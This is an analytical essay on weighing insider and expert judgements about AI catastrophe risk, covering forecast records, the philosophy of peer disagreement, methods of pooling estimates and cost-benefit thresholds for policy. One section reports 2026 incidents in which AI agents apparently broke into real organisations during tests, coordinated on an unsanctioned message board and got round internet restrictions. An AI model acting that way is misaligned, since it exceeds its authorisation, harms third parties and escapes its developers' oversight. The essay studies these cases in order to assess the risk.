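Outsiders who distrust insiders' impressions may fall back on their own, which are often out of date. When researchers released the MATH test in 2021, the best models solved about 5 percent of its problems. They wrote that making models bigger would be an impractical way to get strong results, which would probably require new algorithms. Professional forecasters predicted modest progress by June 2022, but the best score that month was about 50 percent, above the top of their range.

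The researchers were partly right, because some later gains came from new methods, such as having a model write out its reasoning before answering. But a reader who took "needs new algorithms" to mean "not for many years" would have been badly wrong.

Single failures mislead people in a similar way. Suppose someone tries an AI system on five tasks and remembers the worst result. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 97 percent if the system succeeds half the time, 67 percent if it succeeds 80 percent of the time, and 23 percent if it succeeds 95 percent of the time. A story about an embarrassing mistake therefore does little to distinguish a poor system from a good one. Knowing how many of the five tasks went wrong, and whether the five included any that last year's model couldn't do, would be much more useful.

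Careful measurement also goes out of date. Platformer points out that productivity studies lag far behind the tools. The METR trial used models from early 2025, so anyone who cites it in late 2026 as proof that AI slows programmers down makes the same mistake as the MATH forecasters. Insiders are often the first to notice when a new model can do something the old one couldn't, but they are less reliable at judging how much difference this makes to their work.

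The advantage of seeing a model early also doesn't last. Once the company releases the model, anyone can test it, so if an insider says in March that the next system will astonish everyone, outsiders can check by autumn. The evidence stays private for longer only when the claim is about systems the company keeps internal or how its research is going.

### AI agents that attacked real organisations

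In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate of the risk tenfold if outside evaluators found certain dangerous capabilities in AI systems. In 2026 several AI systems acted well beyond what anybody had authorised.

In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to understand how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

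The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. In September it disclosed another incident, and OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got round restrictions on its internet access.

The July attack also shows that insiders who work with a system every day don't necessarily know what it does. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

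The incidents establish that AI agents can break into real organisations that nobody told them to attack, that they can cooperate when their developers intended to keep them apart, and that their developers may be slow to notice. These points were still debated in 2023. The incidents also count against Thorstad's expectation that such errors would shrink as systems learned from broader experience. An agent that hacks a company to find out how a test is scored is far more capable than the one that put a bucket over its head, but it makes a similar error.

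But the 700 agents aren't 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they came from the same developer, took the same test and shared a message board.

The incidents leave most questions about catastrophe open. If METR is right about the agents' goal, they were pursuing a score in one test and had no plan to gain lasting power. The damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it understood what had happened, which fits the sceptics' view that people will notice and respond, but the delay fits the concerned group's fear that people will respond too late.

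It is also unclear how the problem changes as models improve. The Next Web reported on a British government test in which, in 29 percent of simulated runs, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off carried out an attack nobody had requested, compared with 6 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have been more inclined to exceed its instructions, or only better at finishing what both models attempted. These explanations imply very different futures, but a completion rate can't distinguish between them.

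How far the incidents should move someone depends on what they expected. Suppose a person thinks there was an 80 percent chance of seeing incidents like these by now if AI is eventually going to escape control, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't, because careless testing would produce some of them anyway. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a sceptic who gave AI a 1 percent chance of escaping control should go up to about 2 percent, and someone who gave it 20 percent should go up to about 33 percent.

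### Did anyone change their mind?

In public, most people have responded in line with the positions they already held. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Yann LeCun was still saying in September that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The incidents don't refute him, because an agent can break into a company without being as intelligent as a person.

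OpenAI's actions are more informative than these statements. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A delayed product costs money, so this is hard to dismiss as marketing. It shows that OpenAI took the problem of control seriously, but a company could do that while thinking extinction very unlikely.

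There seems to be no published evidence on whether sceptics raised their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's latest panel results are from April and May, before the July attack, and AI Impacts' latest answers are from December 2024. Cybernews polled researchers in October but has no earlier figures for comparison. Asking the 11 sceptics from 2023 the same questions again would be the obvious next step.

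The sceptics aren't strictly committed to a tenfold increase yet. The 2023 question required evaluators to conclude that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, and an investigation of one break-in doesn't establish all three. If evaluators reach that conclusion by the end of 2030, the two groups' median forecasts imply a likelihood ratio of 25 in favour of the concerned group's understanding of AI capabilities. Sceptics who think hacking and self-copying were never the real issue would be much more believable if they said so now than if they waited until then.

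### What to ask an insider

When an insider's claim rests on something outsiders can't see, they can ask what it predicts in public, by when, and who outside the company could check it. Most of the claims in this dispute can be turned into something that passes this test:

| Private claim | What outsiders should see | When | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI makes our engineers three times as fast" | Similar gains in a trial with current tools and few dropouts | Within a year | METR or university economists |
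| "AI leads a quarter of our research" | The same model answers new research questions to specialists' satisfaction | Soon after release | Researchers with unpublished results |
| "Our next model is far more capable" | A large jump on tests whose questions the company has never seen | At release | The owners of the tests |
| "Our models can tell when we are testing them" | Outside researchers find the same in the released versions | Soon after release | Academic and government laboratories |

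The insider should also give a probability. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an insider has private knowledge. The prediction has an 80 percent chance of coming true if the insider has that knowledge, and a 10 percent chance if not. Success would raise the outsider's confidence to 89 percent, and failure would lower it to 18 percent. But if the prediction had a 75 percent chance of coming true even without private knowledge, because it only extends a public trend, success would raise the outsider's confidence to just 52 percent. For this reason, Aschenbrenner's record is weak evidence of private knowledge, even where he was right.

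Both sides should agree on the measure before the result arrives. Otherwise a company can announce that the share of its code written by AI has risen when no one had agreed to use that measure, and a critic can respond to each success by naming a harder task. The same questions apply to dismissive insiders. An engineer who says that the models are obviously nowhere near dangerous, as anyone who works with them can see, should be able to name something the models won't do in the next two years.

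A company sometimes has good reason to keep its evidence secret, for instance if publishing it would help people carry out attacks. It can still give access to someone whom outsiders have reason to trust. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The value of these commitments will depend on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish findings that the companies dislike.

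Some insiders can't offer a prediction of this kind. A researcher may feel sure that a superhuman system would escape control but have nothing outsiders could check before it happens. The researcher could still be right, but outsiders would have only the researcher's confidence to go on, and the developers in METR's trial were also confident but mistaken.

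## Weighing experts who disagree

An outsider who can't test the experts' claims still has to form a judgement from them. After eight weeks of debate in 2023, the median worried participant put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. A minister who asked both groups for advice would need a way to turn those two figures into a policy.

### When an equal disagrees

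Philosophers usually begin with a simpler case. Two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race from the finish line, and each thinks a different horse won. Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, says many people find it obvious that both should suspend judgement until they see a photograph or other evidence.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga defends a general version of this, the equal weight view. On this view, you should give an epistemic peer's opinion as much weight as your own. An epistemic peer is someone you consider as good as yourself at judging the question. If an atheist who gives God's existence a 10 percent chance meets an agnostic who gives it 50 percent, and each regards the other as a peer, both should move to 30 percent. The philosopher David Christensen is also quite sympathetic to splitting the difference.

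Elga's main argument is that favouring your own view over an equal's lets you rate yourself the better judge without evidence. Suppose two forecasters with equal records disagree on 100 unresolved questions. If each favours their own answers, each can conclude, without checking any of them, that the other made most of the mistakes and is therefore the worse forecaster.

He admits that his view seems to have unwelcome consequences. Someone with 99 peers would have to give their own careful thinking only a hundredth of the weight, and anyone with clever friends would apparently have to give up most of their convictions about politics and philosophy.

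Kelly objects that splitting the difference can ignore what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 30 percent, but two people carelessly conclude 70 and 90, meeting at 80 doesn't make either of them reasonable. On Kelly's "total evidence view", people should base their beliefs on all their evidence, both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. Someone who read the original evidence correctly may therefore keep fairly close to their first view, while someone who misread it should change theirs a lot. The debate continues, and Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends meeting peers partway against critics who had already concluded that the view had failed.

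Kelly's view may be right about the experts, but it gives an outsider little help in deciding between them. The sceptic and the worried researcher each believe they read the evidence correctly, and an outsider who could tell which of them did wouldn't need the experts.

A different problem with the equal weight view is that people also disagree about who their peers are. Elga doesn't try to say how one should rate an adviser, a question he calls huge and specific to each subject. But he thinks disagreement about who counts as a peer can let people keep their convictions. Two friends who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each already thinks the other is a poor judge of such matters, and neither has to treat the other as a peer. Similarly, a sceptic about AI risk who thinks worried researchers are also wrong about economic growth and the value of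 long arguments can deny that they are peers, and the researchers can say the same of the sceptic. So under the equal weight view, people have to revise their opinions least in the disputes where they are furthest apart.

One part of Elga's approach is still useful to outsiders. In a passage that Benjamin Sherman quotes, Elga says that when you learn an adviser disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have expected to be in such a disagreement *before* thinking the question through. An outsider can do something similar by deciding how much weight superforecasters and safety researchers deserve before looking at their numbers. After seeing the numbers, it is too easy to decide that the group whose answer you prefer is more reliable.

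### Modesty and its critics

*In defence of epistemic modesty*, by the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis (2017), takes the equal weight view much further. Lewis argues that people should believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would believe, and that their own impression of the arguments should count no more than anyone else's. The average of ten independent and equally unreliable estimates typically has about a third of the error of a single estimate, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

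Lewis has a good question for anyone who rejects the experts because they are biased or have a poor record: how are *you* better? An economist may have political biases, but an amateur can have the same biases and know less economics. Lewis also suggests that people who think they have found an argument the experts missed should test it by showing it to them. If hardly any of the experts change their minds, the argument was probably weaker than it looked.

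When experts are divided, he advises having little confidence in any answer. For AI, that rules out near certainty in either direction, but it doesn't help in choosing between estimates of 2 percent and 10 percent.

Modesty can also lead people to count the same opinion twice. In Lewis's example, Adam thinks a claim is 80 percent likely and Beatrice thinks it is 40 percent likely, but Beatrice defers halfway to Adam and announces 60. Charlie, whose own view is 40, averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60. The average of their original opinions is about 53, and Charlie's is higher because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis's solution is for people to distinguish what they think "by their own lights" from what they think after allowing for everyone else's views, and to publish the first. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent seems to allow for the views of his less worried colleagues already.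 If it does, anyone who averages it with their estimates is counting those views twice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He says that experts sometimes fail in predictable ways because nobody has an incentive to fix the problem, and that a careful outsider can sometimes notice this. He also thinks modesty makes people ignore evidence about themselves. Nearly everyone who has believed they were far more intelligent than any human was mentally ill, so a strictly modest superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, despite having much more specific evidence about what it is.

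Lewis replies that spotting such failures reliably is the hard part. The successful contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. In a comment on his essay, he credits Yudkowsky's intellectual community with one big win, on AI, and little else. This record makes it hard to decide how far to trust the community about AI, because a single success in the relevant field is encouraging but limited evidence.

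The two positions are closer than they sound. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the last chapter of his book, Yudkowsky calls both modesty and immodesty bad rules of thumb because people who apply either tend to overcorrect. Lewis allows that, in difficult cases, a person might work out for themselves how the considerations fit together and defer to experts only on how much each one counts. His example is early astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with rocket engineers about how much acceleration a rocket would need, but they were not experts on whether anybody could build one that produced it. For AI, this suggests asking different people about different premises. A machine-learning researcher may be the right person to ask about what AI systems will be able to do, but not about whether governments could shut them down.

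### Two averages, two answers

An outsider who decides to give both groups equal weight still has to choose how to average them. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. The other common method averages the odds:

pooled odds = √(first odds × second odds)

The simple average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. Averaging the odds gives a lower figure. Twenty percent is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 percent is odds of about 1 to 832, so their geometric mean is about 1 to 58, or 1.7 percent. Both methods weight the two groups equally, but their answers differ by a factor of about six.

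The arithmetic mean suits an outsider who thinks one group is roughly right and the other isn't. If 20 percent and 0.12 percent each have a 50 percent chance of being the correct figure, the laws of probability give about 10 percent.

The geometric mean suits experts who have looked at the same evidence and judged it differently, each with some error. It also gives the same result whether the outsider averages the estimates before or after they are updated on new evidence. For example, when evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the two groups' estimates to 71 and 1.2 percent, the geometric mean of their odds rises tenfold, as it would if the outsider had averaged first. The arithmetic mean gives 53 percent if the outsider averages before updating, but 36 percent if the outsider averages afterwards.

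Each method also has a weakness that matters here:

| The two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 40% and 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. The geometric mean is very sensitive to how close the lower estimate is to zero, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. This sensitivity is a serious fault when the subject is extinction, because people are bad at telling 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent. Methods based on odds often score better than simple averages on ordinary forecasting questions, where extreme estimates come from people who have had practice and feedback, but nobody has had practice forecasting extinction.

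A third possibility is that the experts have independent evidence. An outsider should then work out how far each expert has moved from a common starting point and add up the movements, rather than average the estimates. If both started at 50 percent, then estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent are both strong evidence against catastrophe, and together they imply 0.03 percent, which is lower than either. If both started at 0.1 percent, the worried group has moved a long way up and the sceptics have hardly moved, so the combined answer is 23 percent. The two groups didn't have independent evidence after eight weeks of sharing arguments, but the example shows that the estimates mean little without their starting points.

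For someone who can't tell which group is right, the arithmetic mean seems easier to defend, though using it requires trusting the worried group enough to give it half the weight. An outsider who trusts the sceptics four times as much gets 4.1 percent from a weighted arithmetic mean and 0.35 percent from a weighted geometric one.

### Weighting by past performance

It would be better to base the weights on evidence. The best-known method was developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, and volcanologists have used it to judge the danger from the eruptions on Montserrat. The analyst mixes the questions that need answering with "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which are meant to have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of being above the true value.

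Out of 20 seed questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall between the expert's low and high figures. If only 12 do, the expert is overconfident and scores badly for calibration. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because a well-calibrated expert can still give ranges too wide to be useful, such as predicting that a volcano will erupt between tomorrow and the year 3000. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

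The method works only if skill on the seed questions carries over to the real ones. A volcanologist who judges past eruptions well will probably judge the next one well too. For AI catastrophe, the closest equivalents to seed questions are those that resolved after the 2022 tournament. Accuracy on them had almost no correlation with views about long-range risk, so weighting experts by that accuracy would leave the average roughly unchanged.

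Performance weights could help with the narrower question of how capable AI will become. The tournament's experts forecast AI benchmarks more accurately than its superforecasters did, so an outsider could reasonably give them three times the weight on that question. But this would hardly matter in the later dispute, because both sides there already expected very capable AI by 2100.

### Are the numbers worth averaging?

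The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates of the probability of extinction from AI feelings dressed up as numbers, and think policy shouldn't rely on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a probability can come from a record of similar cases, a well-tested theory or somebody's judgement. Extinction from AI has no similar cases and no such theory, so only judgement is left, and nobody can show that a forecaster has good judgement about events that have never happened. Scoring forecasts doesn't help much with rare events either, because a forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is 0.01 percent is barely penalized.

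Nobody should give these estimates the authority of an insurance table, but officials who refuse to use a number will still act as though the risk were large or small. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people in congressional hearings already assume the risk is big enough to discuss, but rarely state what estimate they are starting from. He also concedes that a policymaker may reasonably prefer an analyst's explanation of a mechanism to a number from strangers on the internet.

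Another answer is to ask for more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn proposes reporting both *belief*, the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility*, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Imagine a six-sided die on which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of the seen faces that have a star.

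Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts who both say 25 percent may mean different things. One might hold [0.25, 0.75, 0], claiming full knowledge of a risky world, while the other holds [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and thinks almost anything could happen. Lohn also shows that the sceptical and worried groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would report 0.1 percent, and a worried person with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would report 25 percent. The worried person would then have no more evidence of danger than the sceptic, and they would disagree about how strong the reasons for reassurance are.

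This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups about their ignorance, but it would be worth finding out. Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, then asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. A minister could learn more from hearing that an expert's 25 percent estimate is based on almost no evidence than from hearing a more precise estimate.

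The arithmetic for combining these triplets is less convincing. Lohn considers one expert who is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another who is 20 percent certain. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 percent, with a plausibility of 100 percent. If the rest is certainty that all will be well, the result depends on the rule used. Dempster's rule gives a belief and plausibility of 4.2 percent, while Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming. Converting a triplet back into a probability is just as sensitive to the method. His formula gives 25 percent for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], but splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, as some analysts do, gives about 50 percent.

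Plausibility alone is also a poor guide to action, because it is high for anything people know little about. Hostile aliens, for example, might seem highly plausible.

Some people make the opposite mistake and treat ignorance as reassuring. Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that AI's consequences are radically uncertain, that nobody could have foreseen the printing press's consequences when it was new either, and that we should go ahead. Scott Alexander replied that not knowing what will happen doesn't mean it will be fine. If astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching, nobody would know what it would do, but almost everyone would worry.

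Alexander is right about the inference, but Cowen also thought that holding AI back would have consequences nobody could foresee, including leaving the technology to rival countries. Alexander's reply also doesn't show that the risk is high, because knowing nothing about a danger doesn't justify putting its probability at 50 percent any more than at zero.

### Decisions that survive the disagreement

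Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A simple calculation helps to find them. If a catastrophe would cost L, and an action costing c would remove a fraction f of the risk p, the action is worth its cost when

p × f × L > c, or p > c / (f × L)

As a rough illustration, count only the 8 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, so that L is $8,000 trillion. The costs and effects below are invented:

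| Action | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of leading models | $10 billion | 1% | 0.0125% |
| Delaying the most dangerous systems for a year | $1 trillion | 1% | 1.25% |
| A long worldwide halt | $50 trillion | 10% | 6.25% |

On these figures, testing is justified at 20 percent, at 1 percent and even at the median sceptic's 0.12 percent, so the two groups can support it without agreeing about anything else. The halt is justified at 20 percent but not at 1 percent. It is also justified at the arithmetic mean of 10 percent but not at the geometric mean of 1.7 percent, so if a government commissioned a single pooled figure, the choice of averaging formula might determine its policy.

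An action can be worth its cost without being the best use of the money. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, the $10 billion spent on testing could save 2 million people. Testing would save more than that, on average, only if the risk were above 2.5 percent.

People may disagree even more about what an action would do than about the risk. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a halt would cut the risk by a tenth and a 40 percent chance that it would raise it by a tenth, for example by driving the work into secret military projects. On average, the halt would remove only 2 percent of the risk, and it would be worth $50 trillion only if the risk were above 31 percent. Even most of the worried group's estimates might be too low to justify it. Someone who favours a halt therefore has to argue both that the danger is large and that a halt would reduce it.

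Governments can also make expensive actions conditional on what evaluators find. Both groups in the 2023 debate said they would be more worried if evaluators found dangerous capabilities such as self-copying. So the two groups could agree now on what should happen in that case, even though the sceptics think it very unlikely. Building the ability to slow down, which the AI company employees asked for in their letter, makes sense at much lower estimates of the risk than actually slowing down.

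The two groups' views also overlap because they disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about this century. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez takes this to mean that many of the same precautions make sense to both groups, even if only one thinks them urgent. Her inference holds for research and lasting institutions, but not for emergency measures, which a sceptic could sensibly put off for fifty years.

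### One claim, step by step

Take the claim that AI systems will escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The first step is to break it into premises that are easier to judge. The figures in the first row below are the two groups' medians, and the totals are close to their final estimates of catastrophe. (Those estimates also covered people misusing AI, which this example ignores.) The three rows in between are hypothetical numbers that fit the totals:

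| Premise, given the ones before it | Worried | Sceptical | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at nearly all mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% | Yes, as it happens |
| Some of these systems pursue harmful goals that nobody intended | 70% | 20% | Partly, from tests and incidents |
| People fail to stop them | 50% | 3% | Hardly, except in small cases |
| The damage is permanent and on the scale of extinction | 65% | 22% | No |
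| All four | 20% | 0.12% | |

The second step is to look for evidence on the premises that outsiders can check. Developments on the first premise roughly match what both groups expected. The break-ins of 2026 should lead the sceptics to raise their 20 percent estimate for the second premise somewhat. The break-ins are weaker evidence about the third premise, because people did stop the agents, though not quickly.

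The next step is to discount experts who share their sources. If the errors of the 11 people in each group have a correlation of 0.5, the group provides about as much evidence as two independent experts, so it makes sense to treat each group's view as a single opinion.

The outsider then has to pool the estimates, and the result depends on whether they pool the premises or the conclusions. Taking the arithmetic mean of each row and multiplying gives 4.6 percent, less than half of the 10 percent that comes from averaging the totals. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling the premises gives 2.4 percent and pooling the totals gives 1.7 percent. The answers differ because the worried group is more worried at every step after the first. If they are right that people would fail to stop such systems, they are probably right about some of the other premises too, and averaging row by row loses that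 connection. Pooling the totals is therefore better when each group's views on the premises are connected, while pooling the premises would be better if the outsider had asked different specialists about each one, as Lewis's astronomers and rocket engineers suggest.

The choice of groups can also change the result. If the outsider adds the researchers in AI Impacts' survey as a third group, the arithmetic mean stays at 10 percent and the geometric mean rises to 3.1 percent. The median in that survey was 10 percent, on a somewhat broader question.

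An outsider with no reason to favour either group could then say that the risk is between 1 and 10 percent. This range is the spread of answers that defensible methods produce from the same opinions, not a confidence interval. Someone with good reasons to trust one group more should give an estimate outside it. The outsider should say which weights and method they used, and that most of the disagreement is about whether people could stop a system that was doing serious harm.

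They should also say what would change the answer. If evaluators find the dangerous capabilities by the end of 2030, the groups' forecasts imply that the median sceptic would rise to 1 percent and the median worried participant to 25 percent. The arithmetic mean would then be 13 percent and the geometric mean 5.5 percent, so the choice of formula would matter much less than it does now.
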